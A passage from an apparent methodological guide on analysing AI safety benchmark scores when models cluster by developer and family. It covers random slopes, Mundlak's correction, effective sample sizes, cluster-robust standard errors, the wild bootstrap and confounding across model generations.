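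With random slopes, *τ*² becomes the variance between developers at *x* = 0, so analysts usually shift the capability scale to make zero the average. Suppose that developers' intercepts have a standard deviation of 10 points at the average, and that their slopes have a standard deviation of 3 points per unit and are unrelated to the intercepts. Four units above average, the developers' expected scores would have a standard deviation of 15.6 points.

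*DEPART* (2026), a study of how evenly language models perform across languages, gives a good reason to include random slopes. One of its predictors is fertility, the number of pieces into which a model's tokenizer splits a word. Different tokenizers put different languages at a disadvantage, so *DEPART* estimates a separate fertility slope for each model. A single common slope averages opposing slopes toward zero, which could easily be mistaken for no effect. *DEPART* also notes that fixed interactions would be equivalent to random slopes without shrinkage and less stable in a sample of its size.

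Small samples often cannot support random slopes. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of conflicting word meanings in translation, tried two versions with random slopes for each model. Both produced singular fits, in which the software typically estimates a variance of zero or a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. The study then dropped the slopes and kept a random intercept for each model. A singular fit shows that the data are insufficient to estimate how the slopes vary, not that the slopes are equal.

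### Pass/fail answers and benchmark items

The equations so far use one score per model. Benchmarks usually record a pass or a fail on each item, and all the models answer the same items. Models and items are therefore crossed, whereas families are nested in developers. For model *i* and item *j*, the equation becomes

logit P(model *i* passes item *j*) = *μ* + *b x*ᵢ + *a*_d + *g*_f + *m*ᵢ + *q*ⱼ

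The intercept *q*ⱼ describes how easy the item is, and its variance measures how much items differ in difficulty. The intercept *m*ᵢ belongs to the individual model and plays the same role as the earlier *e*ᵢ. Because of the logit, the same developer effect changes the pass rate less near the top of the scale. For example, an *a*_d of 0.71 raises a pass rate of 50% to 67%, but raises one of 90% only to 95%.

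The analysis will run without *m*ᵢ, so the term is easy to forget. But a model that is unusually lax for its family will be lax on all 400 items, and without *m*ᵢ the software treats these as 400 separate pieces of evidence about the developer or capability. This makes the standard errors much too small.

*INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) comes closest to the design described here, though it tests knowledge in many languages rather than safety. It gives each model family a random intercept and a random slope on the logarithm of model size, and adds random intercepts for languages and items. For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, it counts only the active parameters. Its equation has no intercept for individual models, so its standard error for the effect of size may be too small.

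The share of variance due to developers again depends on whether it is calculated for single answers or for models' scores. On the logit scale, the randomness of a single pass or fail has a fixed variance of *π*²/3, or about 3.29. Suppose the variances are 0.5 for developers, 0.5 for models within developers and 1.5 for items, with no separate family effect. Developers then account for half of the variance in models' underlying tendencies, but only about 9% of the variance in single answers.

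An analyst can also add a random effect for each combination of developer and item. The variance of this effect would measure how much developers differ on particular requests beyond the differences in their overall scores. Stewart and colleagues tested for such differences one item at a time.

### Why the random-intercept slope is a blend

The mixed model above assumes that a developer's intercept is uncorrelated with the capability of its models. If developers with more capable models also spend more on safety, this assumption is false and the estimate of *b* is hard to interpret.

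The algebra is simple when every developer has the same number of models. With the sums from the earlier decomposition, where *A* refers to developer averages and *D* to deviations within developers, the slope of the random-intercept model is

*b* = [*D*_xy + (1 − *w*) *A*_xy] / [*D*_xx + (1 − *w*) *A*_xx]

At *w* = 0 this is the pooled slope. As *w* approaches 1, the developer averages drop out and the result approaches the fixed-effects slope. In between, the estimate blends the within-developer slope with the between-developer slope. In the first invented data set these are −2 and 6.67, and the blend depends heavily on the ICC:

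| ICC | *w* with three models per developer | Random-intercept slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | −1.7 |

(The table takes the ICC as given. The invented scores lie exactly on a line within each developer, so software that estimated *σ*² from them would find it to be practically zero and return a slope near −2. Real scores are noisier.)

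At an ICC of 0.5, the estimated slope is a four-point rise in refusal per unit of capability. This is wrong for every developer and too low to describe the differences between developers. At an ICC of 0.9, capability appears to have no effect. Adding more developers of the same kind would make these misleading estimates more precise without correcting them. Adding many more models per developer would help, because *w* would approach 1.

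If the within-developer and between-developer slopes are equal, blending them is harmless and gives a more precise estimate than fixed effects do. A random intercept accounts for clustering but only partly removes confounding.

### Mundlak's correction

Mundlak (1978), in *On the Pooling of Time Series and Cross Section Data*, proposed a remedy, which is to include the group average as a predictor. Here that means the average capability of the developer's models:

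*y*ᵢ = *μ* + *b*_W *x*ᵢ + *θ x̄*_d + *a*_d + *e*ᵢ

The coefficient *b*_W is now the within-developer slope, identical to the one from a fixed-effects regression. The coefficient *θ* is the between-developer slope minus the within-developer slope. For the first invented data set the equation is

*y*ᵢ = 26.67 − 2*x*ᵢ + 8.67 *x̄*_d

Adding −2 and 8.67 gives the between-developer slope of 6.67. The 8.67 is the predicted difference in refusal rate between two equally capable models whose developers' average capabilities differ by 1. Developers A and B have average capabilities of 2 and 5. If each released a model with a capability of 4, the equation would predict a refusal rate 26 points higher for B's model, since 3 × 8.67 = 26.

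An equivalent version shows both slopes directly:

*y*ᵢ = *μ* + *b*_W (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*_d) + *b*_B *x̄*_d + *a*_d + *e*ᵢ

With families nested in developers, the same approach gives three slopes. The first compares models within a family, which mostly differ in size. The second compares the averages of a developer's families, which mostly belong to different generations. The third compares developers. Separating these slopes could be worthwhile for sycophancy, for example, where newer generations did better than older ones in Bosnjakovic's data, whatever the effect of size may be.

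The blog of the statistics package Stata presents the equation as a test. If *θ* is zero, the group effects are uncorrelated with the predictor and an ordinary random-intercept model is adequate. With few developers, though, the test could easily miss a large difference between the slopes, so it seems better to keep the developer average in the equation regardless of the result.

Mundlak's correction separates the two slopes, but it does not make the between-developer slope causal. In the invented data, the 6.67 could reflect larger safety budgets, looser graders or anything else that correlates with a developer's average capability. The between-developer slope also depends on which models are in the sample. If an analyst tests only the smallest models from one company, that company's *x̄*_d will be too low. The within-developer slope does not have this problem in a linear model, but in a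 logistic model it only approximately matches the fixed-effects estimate.

### Fixed or random effects?

Economists and political scientists tend to prefer fixed effects, while education researchers and epidemiologists often use random effects. Lee's *On the Issues of Fixed Effects vs. Random Effects Econometric Models* describes how the two views of the group terms led to two different estimators. Mundlak objected to this distinction. When the equation includes the group averages, both approaches give the same within-group slope.

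Fixed effects need fewer assumptions. They allow any relation between a developer's level and the capability of its models, even if the analyst doesn't add developer averages to the regression. They also don't assume that developers' levels come from a normal distribution, which is useful in AI because the main developers are a small set of well-known companies, not a random sample. Estimating *τ*² adds little if an analyst only wants to know whether larger models are safer than smaller ones within Qwen and within Gemma.

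Random effects allow estimates that fixed effects do not. Stewart and colleagues found that closed models passed more HarmBench items than open-weight models. Many companies release only one kind, and fixed effects discard any comparison between such companies. A mixed model can include closed or open weights as a predictor and estimate how much variance between developers remains, though the comparison is still confounded by other differences between the companies. A mixed model also produces a forecast for a developer outside the sample, and developers with only one model contribute to its estimates of the differences between companies.

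Bell, Fairbrother and Jones (2019), in *Fixed and random effects models*, compare fixed effects, ordinary random effects, and random effects with separate within-group and between-group slopes. They argue that the last is the most general and has all the strengths of the other two. McNeish and Kelley (2019) are more even-handed. They point out that fixed and random effects each have limitations that can keep them from answering particular questions, and discuss ways to combine features of both.

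For safety benchmarks, Bell and colleagues' preferred version seems like a good default when there are enough developers to estimate a variance. With only three or four developers, the estimate of *τ*² is little more than a guess, and fixed effects are the simpler choice.

### Two safety scores as joint outcomes

In a regression, one variable predicts the other. This is awkward when both are safety scores, because there is usually no reason to treat refusal as the predictor and sycophancy as the outcome. A bivariate model treats both as outcomes:

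*y*₁ᵢ = *μ*₁ + *a*₁_d + *e*₁ᵢ

*y*₂ᵢ = *μ*₂ + *a*₂_d + *e*₂ᵢ

The two developer effects come from a joint normal distribution with correlation *ρ*_between, and the two residuals come from another with correlation *ρ*_within. If higher scores mean safer behavior on both benchmarks, a high *ρ*_between means that developers whose models refuse more on average also tend to have less sycophantic models. A high *ρ*_within means that, among models from the same developer, those that refuse more tend to be less sycophantic. Adding each model's capability and its developer's average capability to both equations would give the correlations among equally capable models.

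The expected correlation in a pooled analysis is √(ICC₁ ICC₂) *ρ*_between + √((1 − ICC₁)(1 − ICC₂)) *ρ*_within. This has the same form as the earlier formula for *r*_pooled, but with true variance shares in place of sample shares.

One advantage of the bivariate model over correlating the developers' averages is that it estimates *ρ*_between separately from the variation between individual models, some of which remains in the averages. Suppose that the developer effects on the two scores are unrelated, both ICCs are 0.5, and *ρ*_within is 0.8. With three models per developer, the averages will still have an expected correlation of about 0.2.

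#### A precedent from human languages

Linguists have a similar problem because languages inherit features from common ancestors. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, fitted the bivariate model to two well-known correlations, with languages in place of AI models and language families in place of developers. He used Bayesian methods, so each result is a posterior mean with a 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.

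The first correlation is between prefixes and prepositions. Languages that put grammatical markers at the start of words also tend to put words like "in" before the noun. The second is between the number of people who speak a language and the number of distinct sounds it has.

| | Prefixes and prepositions (422 languages) | Speakers and sounds (1,182 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.79 (0.57 to 0.99) | 0.39 (0.34 to 0.44) |
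| Between families | 0.71 (0.49 to 0.86) | 0.58 (0.41 to 0.73) |
| Within families | 0.50 (−0.67 to 0.98) | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) |

The second correlation exists only between families, and within them it is close to zero and, if anything, slightly negative. Jäger concludes that population size probably does not affect the number of sounds directly, and that a third factor connected with geography is responsible. The same pattern in two safety scores would point to causes that affect a whole company, such as its policies or budget.

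For prefixes and prepositions, the within-family correlation has a posterior mean of 0.50, but the interval covers almost every possible value, so the mean alone is badly misleading. The interval is this wide even with 422 languages because the data contain little information about differences within families. Each language supplies one of five categories for prefixes and one of two for prepositions, and most of the underlying variation lies between families.

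Safety scores based on hundreds of prompts are more informative than such categories, but there are far fewer models than languages. If the true correlation were zero, estimates from 26 models across eight developers would have standard errors of very roughly 0.24 within developers and 0.38 between them.

Jäger points out two weaknesses of family intercepts. With them, Spanish is expected to be as similar to Greek as to Portuguese, because all three are Indo-European. The expected degree of resemblance is also the same in the Mongolic family, which is about 700 to 800 years old, as in Afro-Asiatic, which is more than 10,000 years old. He therefore added a family tree with branch lengths, so that the expected similarity of two languages depends on their distance on the tree. The within-family correlation for prefixes and prepositions was then 0.35, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.62. The correlation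 for speakers and sounds remained near zero.

Developer intercepts have the same weaknesses, since they treat two sizes of Llama-3 as no more closely related than a Llama-3 model and the first LLaMA. A tree of models could improve on this, but a model like Alpaca, which has links to both Meta and OpenAI, would need more than one parent. Developers also often don't disclose which other models they used to generate training data.

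### Which groups AI evaluations include

Mixed-effects models are becoming common in AI evaluation, but they usually group the questions and not the models. *Lost in Delusion* (2026), which tests how chatbots respond to users with delusions or in distress, is a typical safety example. It uses a logistic model for its pass/fail outcome, with random intercepts for the simulated user and the conversation and a fixed effect for each language model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) also treats language models as fixed effects and groups the questions into clusters. It recommends a random intercept for each question as well as each cluster, because the comparison gets its precision from the models answering the same questions. A tutorial from tidyverse, a collection of software for the statistics language R, also uses a random intercept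 for each question when comparing three models.

These choices are sensible if the aim is to compare particular models, but they don't show how much developers differ, because a fixed effect for each model already absorbs the effect of its developer.

*Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) studies how favourably models write about brands, using random intercepts for provider, brand, language and prompt. It has no separate term for models within a provider, so the provider variance would combine a company's general tendencies with the peculiarities of the model tested.

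#### HiBayES

The most general framework is *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It provides software and worked examples for Bayesian mixed-effects models of evaluation results. Luettgau and colleagues particularly recommend partial pooling for expensive tests with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation.

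The first example shows how grouping changes an average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items correctly. A plain average over all items would be about 78%, because most items test reasoning. The hierarchical model weights the two domains equally and puts overall performance midway between the two scores. If the groups were developers, it would similarly keep Alibaba's eight models from dominating an average over companies.

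The second example compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o and nests subdomains within domains and domains within models. The third covers four models on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with terms for the model, the task, its difficulty and the amount of reasoning. Models mostly either passed a given task on every attempt or failed it on every attempt. A binomial distribution does not allow for this, so Luettgau and colleagues used a beta-binomial distribution, which lets the success rate vary more between tasks and fitted the data better. Repeated jailbreak attempts may well produce the same pattern.

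| Work | Grouping levels | Developer or family level |
|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Model, domain and subdomain; or model, task, difficulty and reasoning effort | None |
| *INCLUDE-2.0* | Family, language, item | Family |
| *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* | Provider, brand, language, prompt | Provider |
| *DEPART* | Combinations of model, benchmark and language | None |
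| *Lost in Delusion* | Simulated user, conversation | None |

None of these combines safety scores with a developer or family level. Luettgau and colleagues could hardly have included one in their examples, since the second has one model from each of two companies and the third has three models from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. They do mention families and developers as possible sources of variation, and suggest using experience with earlier models from the same developer to set a prior, the range of values considered plausible before seeing the data.

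Anyone who adds a developer level to *HiBayES* should also reconsider its example priors. Several of them imply that group differences have a standard deviation of around 0.1 on the logit scale. This does little harm in the first example because each domain has over a thousand items. But if each developer had only three models, which varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, and *τ* were 0.1, then *w* would be only 0.11, and most of the difference between developers would be lost from the estimates.

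As future work, Luettgau and colleagues propose predicting an untested model's results from those of another model by the same developer or in the same family. At an ICC of 0.5, with capability held equal, knowing the scores of three other models from the same developer would reduce the standard deviation of the prediction error by about 21%. Even an unlimited number of them would reduce it by only 29%, because half of the variance is between models from the same developer.

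## Standard errors when there are few developers

An analyst who only wants to describe existing models can keep the pooled correlation and correct its margin of error for clustering by developer. The size of the correction depends on how many models each developer supplies and how similar those models are. Even a large sample can lose most of its precision if a few companies made most of the models.

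### A sample of 192 models

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* has the largest sample of the safety studies discussed so far. Joshua Fonseca Rivera, Neil Shah and colleagues ran up to 192 chat models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total. They fitted a separate item response model to each benchmark, giving each chat model eight ability estimates. They then correlated these estimates across the 134 chat models that had a valid score on every question.

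Three factors explain 77% of the variance in the abilities. The first is refusal strictness, which is reflected in both HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two tests of harmful requests that correlate at 0.89. The second is truthfulness. The third is contextual harm, which is based on AdvBench (harmful instructions) and Health-ORSC (health-related requests), which correlate at 0.58.

The paper describes no adjustment for developer at any stage. To check that short versions of the benchmarks work on new models, for example, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues held back a quarter of the models at random. A Qwen model in that quarter would nearly always have siblings among the models used to choose the questions, so the errors could be larger for a new company's models. The test for the number of factors compares the real data with random data in which all rows are independent. Related models can produce larger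 chance patterns than that, which makes the third factor less certain. (Two of the paper's other criteria already favour two factors.)

The paper also contains good evidence that the models are related. Of the 8,911 pairs among the 134 models, 41 are so similar in ability that they cannot be distinguished by a 40-question test on any benchmark. Both models come from the same developer in 24 of these 41 pairs (59%), compared with about 8% of pairs among the 169 models that answered every benchmark.

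### The effective number of models

The 192 models come from 36 developers. Alibaba supplied 36 models, Mistral 19, OpenAI 17, Google 16 and Z.ai 12, while eleven developers supplied one each. The average is 5.3 models per developer, but most models belong to much larger developer groups. Averaged over models instead of developers, the group size is 14.7, which is the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the number of models (2,826/192).

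Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, explain how to turn this into a correction. The Moulton formula, named after the economist Brent Moulton, gives the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of a regression slope:

variance factor = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC_x × ICC_y

Here *m* is the size-weighted average group size, and each ICC is the share of one score's variance that lies between developers. If both ICCs are 0.5, which is an assumption, not an estimate from these data, the factor is 1 + 13.7 × 0.25 = 4.4, and the effective number of models is 192/4.4, or about 43. Using the plain average group size of 5.3 would wrongly give 92.

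Because the formula multiplies the two ICCs, clustering does no harm to the standard error if either score is unrelated to developer. A strict company's models then all have high safety scores, but they are spread evenly over the other score and do not tilt the line in either direction. (Strictly speaking, ICC_y should be the ICC of the regression errors. This equals the ICC of the score itself only when the two scores are unrelated, so the formula is a rough guide for a correlation like 0.58.)

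The published correlations use 134 models, and the paper does not list these by developer. If the rest dropped out evenly, the size-weighted average group would be about 12. The 95% interval around the correlation of 0.58 between AdvBench and Health-ORSC would then depend on the ICCs as follows:

| Assumed ICC of both scores | Variance factor | Effective number of models | 95% interval around 0.58 |
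|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 134 | 0.46 to 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 93 | 0.43 to 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 3.7 | 36 | 0.31 to 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 17 | 0.13 to 0.83 |

The rough ICCs from Bosnjakovic's data ran from 0.27 to 0.80, so the last three rows are all plausible. At an ICC of 0.5, AdvBench and Health-ORSC are still clearly related, but the relation could be fairly weak or quite strong. The correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench is much more precise, with an interval of 0.79 to 0.94. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe truthfulness as nearly independent of refusal strictness because the two factors correlate at only 0.01. With 36 effective models, that result is compatible with a true correlation of 0.3 in either direction.

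The 26 chat models in *Safetywashing* have a size-weighted average group size of 4.6. If both ICCs are 0.5, they are equivalent to about 14 independent models by the same formula.

#### Fewer models can be more precise

Adding models from a developer that already has many can make a pooled correlation less precise. If an analyst kept at most five models per developer from the roster of 192, only 103 models would remain, but with both ICCs at 0.5 the effective number would rise from 43 to 61. The full sample includes 36 Alibaba models, which have a lot in common and reduce the weight on developers that would add more information.

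Anyone trimming a sample like this should pick the five models at random, or by a rule fixed before looking at the scores. Averaging the results of many random picks avoids depending on a single pick. A mixed-effects regression achieves much the same by giving less weight to each additional model from the same developer.

### Cluster-robust standard errors

The Moulton formula needs values for the ICCs, and it assumes that all models from one developer resemble each other equally. A cluster-robust standard error avoids both requirements by using the regression's own errors. For a regression of safety score *y* on another score *x*, let *û*ᵢ be the residual of model *i*, the distance of its score from the fitted line. The estimated variance of the slope is

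Σ_d [ Σ_{i in d} (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*) *û*ᵢ ]² / [ Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)² ]²

The numerator adds up the products (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)*û*ᵢ within each developer, squares each developer's total, and sums the squares. If a developer has two models with products of 3 and 3, they contribute (3 + 3)² = 36, compared with 9 + 9 = 18 if the models were treated as independent. Products of 3 and −3 would contribute 0, because the two models' errors pull the slope estimate in opposite directions.

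The standard error is the square root of this variance. If the analyst first rescales both scores to a variance of 1, the slope is the Pearson correlation, and the method tests whether the correlation is zero. Models from the same developer can be related in any way, but the method assumes that different developers are independent. Models that one company fine-tuned from another's weights violate this assumption.

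Fixed effects do not remove the need for clustering, because two models of the same generation may still have similar errors.

The analyst must also decide whether to cluster by family or by developer. Cameron and Miller (2025) describe the common practice of trying ever broader nested groups until the standard error stops growing much. But broader groups are fewer, which makes the standard error itself noisier. For safety scores, developer seems the better starting point because a developer's refusal policies often carry over from one family to the next.

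#### Few groups

Cluster-robust standard errors are reliable with many groups but tend to be too small with few. One reason is that least squares fits the line to the sample, which leaves the residuals closer to zero than the true errors. Another is that the numerator of the variance formula has only one squared term per developer. With eight developers, it is roughly as unreliable as a variance estimated from eight observations, and a critical value of 1.96 does not account for that.

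Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, measured how much this matters. They simulated groups of 30 observations in which half the variance of both the predictor and the errors lay between groups, the same ICCs as in the example above. They then tested a hypothesis that was true, so a correct test at the 5% level would reject it 5% of the time. With ordinary standard errors, the test rejected it 43% to 50% of the time. Cluster-robust standard errors were far better but still rejected it too often:

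| Number of groups | Cluster-robust | Cluster-robust with jackknife correction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| 20 | 8.1% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 11.8% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 20.8% | 13.8% |

*Safetywashing*, with eight developers, would fall between the last two rows if its developers had equal numbers of models.

#### Unequal groups

Unequal group sizes raise the false rejection rate further. In another simulation with ten groups, half with 10 observations and half with 50, the rate was 18.3%. With equal groups, it was 12.6% for groups of 10 and 11.5% for groups of 100.

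Cameron and Miller describe a measure of this problem that Carter, Schnepel and Steigerwald proposed, the effective number of clusters. If *γ*_d is developer *d*'s contribution to the variance of the slope, the measure is

*G** = (Σ *γ*_d)² / Σ *γ*_d²

The effective number of developers, *G**, equals the actual number if all developers contribute equally to the variance. In the roster of 192 models, with both ICCs at 0.5, Alibaba alone contributes about 41% of the variance, and *G** is about 5. Carter and colleagues found that tests became unreliable when *G** was below 20. Limiting the roster to five models per developer would raise *G** to about 23.

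The effective number of models (43) indicates how precise the correlation is, and the effective number of clusters (5) indicates how well that precision can be estimated. An analyst could therefore have a reasonably precise correlation and a very poor estimate of its standard error. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (Cameron and Miller, 2022) notes that the "few clusters" problem can occur even with many clusters. *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* (MacKinnon, 2025) adds that analysts cannot know when they have enough clusters, because other features of the sample can matter greatly.

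### Remedies for few developers

#### Small-sample corrections

The simplest correction replaces the normal distribution with a *t* distribution whose degrees of freedom are one less than the number of developers. With ten developers, the critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.26, and a *p*-value of 0.05 becomes 0.08. Cameron and Miller treat this correction as the minimum, along with slightly enlarging the residuals, which most software does automatically.

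Stronger corrections enlarge the residuals more for groups with more influence on the fitted line. In one study with 30 to 40 groups, such a correction raised the standard errors by 10% to 50%. Analysts can also calculate the degrees of freedom from the data. When the groups are unequal, the result is often well below the number of developers.

#### The wild cluster bootstrap

A bootstrap creates many artificial data sets from the real one to find out how a statistic varies by chance. In the wild cluster bootstrap, the analyst flips the signs of whole developers' errors. To test whether capability and refusal are related, the steps are:

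1. Regress refusal on capability and divide the slope by its cluster-robust standard error. Call the result *t*.
2. Assume that there is no relation. Every model's predicted refusal score is then the overall average, and its error is its distance from that average.
3. Toss a coin for each developer. On heads, leave the errors of all its models alone, and on tails, reverse all their signs. Add the errors back to the average to get an artificial set of refusal scores.
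4. Regress the artificial scores on the real capability scores and calculate *t* again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, for instance 999 times. The *p*-value is the share of artificial *t* values that are larger than the real one in absolute size.

Tossing one coin per developer preserves the similarity among its models while breaking any link with capability. To get a confidence interval, the analyst repeats the test for a range of possible slopes and keeps those with a *p*-value of at least 0.05.

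In Cameron and colleagues' main simulation, this method's false rejection rate was statistically indistinguishable from 5%, even with five groups. But with five developers, the method can produce only 16 different absolute values of *t*, so the *p*-value can be determined only in steps of 1/16, or about 0.06. With eight developers, it can produce 128. For fewer than ten groups, Cameron and Miller recommend Matthew Webb's version, which multiplies each group's errors by one of six numbers instead of 1 or −1.

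The bootstrap may not always be the best choice. Imbens and Kolesár found that corrected standard errors with data-based degrees of freedom did better than the bootstrap with five and ten groups. Cameron and Miller suspect that the comparison was unfair at ten groups because Imbens and Kolesár may have skipped step 2. The bootstrap performed well with very unequal groups in simulations by MacKinnon and Webb, but those had 50 groups. A sample with eight developers and one dominant company is a harder case, so reporting results from both the bootstrap and the corrected standard errors would be sensible.

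#### Shuffling whole developers

A permutation test compares the real result with results from randomly reshuffled data. The analyst has to shuffle developers rather than individual models, or the test will treat related models as independent.

A permutation test works best for a characteristic of the developer. Suppose four of ten developers release only closed models and the other six release only open-weight models. There are 210 ways to choose four developers out of ten. If the closed group's actual advantage in refusal is larger than it would be under any other choice of four, the one-sided *p*-value is 1/210, or about 0.005. With six developers split three and three, there are only 20 ways, so the *p*-value can't go below 0.05.

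For a correlation between two scores, the analyst would keep each developer's first set of scores in place and exchange the second sets between developers. Two developers can only exchange sets of the same size. Alibaba, Mistral, OpenAI, Google and Z.ai each have a number of models that no other developer in the roster has, so the scores of their models, 100 of the 192, would never move. Trimming the sample to equal numbers of models per developer or using one average per developer also solves this problem, although averages can only show the between-developer correlation.

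#### Leaving out one developer at a time

The most transparent check is to recalculate the correlation without each developer in turn, which shows whether the result depends on one company. Merrill and colleagues did this for their forecasting result, and Wang and colleagues did it for the share of safety variation that lies between organisations.

The range of these results is not a confidence interval. Each recalculation still uses nearly all the same developers, so the results vary much less than they would across fresh samples. The jackknife corrects for this. If *r* is the full-sample result, *r*₍d₎ is the result without developer *d*, and *G* is the number of developers, then

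standard error = √[ ((*G* − 1)/*G*) × Σ_d (*r*₍d₎ − *r*)² ]

For a regression slope, this is essentially the jackknife correction in the simulation table above. It makes a large difference to Wang and colleagues' result for blackmail, where the seven recalculated shares ranged from 27% to 39% around the full-sample 34%. Even if the other five shares were all exactly 34%, the jackknife standard error would be about 8 percentage points. A 95% interval would extend at least 16 points either side, far beyond the published range. The jackknife is rough with seven groups, so this calculation indicates the minimum caution needed and does not give a proper interval.

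### Clusters of questions

AI evaluation reports increasingly include clustered standard errors, but the clusters are usually groups of questions. Evan Miller of Anthropic recommends these standard errors in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for benchmarks whose questions come in groups. DROP, for instance, has several questions about each passage, and MGSM includes each maths problem in several languages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several answers wrong.

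Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error then indicates how far a model's score might move with a different sample. For Anthropic models, clustering had these effects:

| Benchmark | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
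| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Safety benchmarks can have the same problem. If a benchmark presents each harmful request in ten jailbreak templates, the ten prompts for each request form a cluster.

These corrections apply to the score of one model or the difference between two particular models. They do not measure how a correlation would change with a different set of developers, and adding questions does not increase the number of developers. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the average refusal rate across the industry and tests three models from each of eight developers. Refusal rates have a standard deviation of 10 points between developers and another 10 points between models from the same developer. The average is around 70%, and each model answers its own random sample of questions.

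| Developers | Models | Questions per model | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 | 400 | 4.11 points |
| 8 | 24 | 4,000 | 4.09 points |
| 16 | 48 | 400 | 2.91 points |

Doubling the number of developers reduces the standard error by 29%, while using ten times as many questions has almost no effect on it. More questions do reduce the noise in individual scores that pulls correlations towards zero. But the benchmarks in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* already have 200 to 1,318 questions each, so adding more would probably help little.

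An analysis with one row per answer has clusters by both developer and question. Cameron and Miller give a formula for this case that adds the variance clustered by developer to the variance clustered by question, then subtracts the variance clustered by each combination of the two so that the overlap isn't counted twice. The smaller number of clusters limits the reliability of the result, and in a safety study that is almost always the number of developers. Cameron and Miller knew of no ideal method for two-way clustering with few groups in one direction.

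## What comparisons within a family cannot rule out

Comparing models only with others from the same developer removes every constant difference between companies. Two scores may still correlate after that without one affecting the other, because companies change their training methods over time and build on one another's models. A developer's models may also differ so little that noise hides a real relation, and the comparison can remove the effect that an analyst is looking for.

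### Training recipes change between generations

Suppose that a developer releases three generations, each with a small and a large model, and puts more work into safety training each time:

| Generation | Capability | Requests refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2 | 50, 50 |
| Second | 3, 4 | 65, 65 |
| Third | 5, 6 | 80, 80 |

Within each generation, the more capable model refuses no more often than the other. But a regression with developer fixed effects finds that refusal rises by 6.9 points per unit of capability, and the within-developer correlation is 0.96. This is time-varying confounding: safety training improved along with capability, and developer fixed effects adjust only for differences that stay constant over time. The example is probably realistic, since the newer generation scored as safer in 26 of Bosnjakovic's 30 comparisons.

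An intercept for each release year would remove any trend that all developers share, such as the spread of a published training method. It would not remove one company's decision to tighten its own policy. A stronger remedy is a separate intercept for each developer *d* in each generation *g*, which usually means one for each family:

*y*ᵢ = *a*_dg + *b x*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ

In the example, this gives a slope of zero. It also requires a much larger sample, because there are more intercepts to estimate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true within-family correlation of 0.5 at the 5% level, an analyst needs about 28 more models than families, such as 14 families of three models each or 28 families of two.

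Existing samples rarely come close. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on data that tends to make models misbehave, and measured how much worse each one became. On their scale, 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Two developers have models from more than one generation:

| Developer | Older generation | Newer generation |
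|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen3-8B: 0.236; Qwen3-32B: 0.197 | Qwen3.8-27B: 0.001 |
| Google | Gemma-3-4B: 0.217; Gemma-3-12B: 0.220 | Gemma-4-31B: 0.079 |

By a simple calculation from these scores, about 98% of the variation within the two developers lies between generations. Family intercepts would discard that variation and leave only two pairs of models for estimating a slope. Developer intercepts would keep it, but we couldn't tell what the slope measured. For example, Domingues and colleagues suspect that Qwen3.8 barely changed because its unusual architecture made their fine-tuning method less effective, a cause unrelated to how much work Alibaba put into safety.

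Analysts who use family intercepts also assume that all sizes in a family share a training recipe. Safety training can still vary with size if a developer trains its small models on the outputs of its largest one, or tests only the flagship thoroughly before release. Family intercepts cannot correct for this, so analysts have to check the developer's documentation.

### Models with parents at two companies

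Nous Research makes its Hermes models by fine-tuning other organisations' models, including Meta's Llama. DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on text generated by its reasoning model, R1. Like Alpaca, these models have links to more than one company.

Crossed intercepts for the base model and the post-training organisation can handle such models, but only if some organisations have worked on several bases. These invented refusal rates show how an analyst separates the two effects:

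| Post-training by | Qwen base | Llama base |
|---|---|---|
| The base model's own developer | 80% (Alibaba) | 85% (Meta) |
| DeepSeek | 60% | 50% |

DeepSeek's two models differ by 10 points, which the analyst attributes to the bases. Compared with DeepSeek's post-training on the same base, Alibaba's adds 20 points and Meta's adds 35. By this estimate, Meta's post-training is 15 points stricter than Alibaba's, although the two companies' own models differ by only 5. The estimate assumes that post-training has the same effect on every base. The analyst cannot test that assumption with these four scores, because all four were needed to estimate the effects. Models from a second outside organisation that had fine-tuned both bases would provide a check.

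#### Thousands of fine-tunes, grouped by base

*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) controlled for the base model in data from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard has a column for the base model, but the model listed there is usually itself a fine-tune of another model. Jin and colleagues used the other columns to work out the origin of 3,360 of the 4,576 models.
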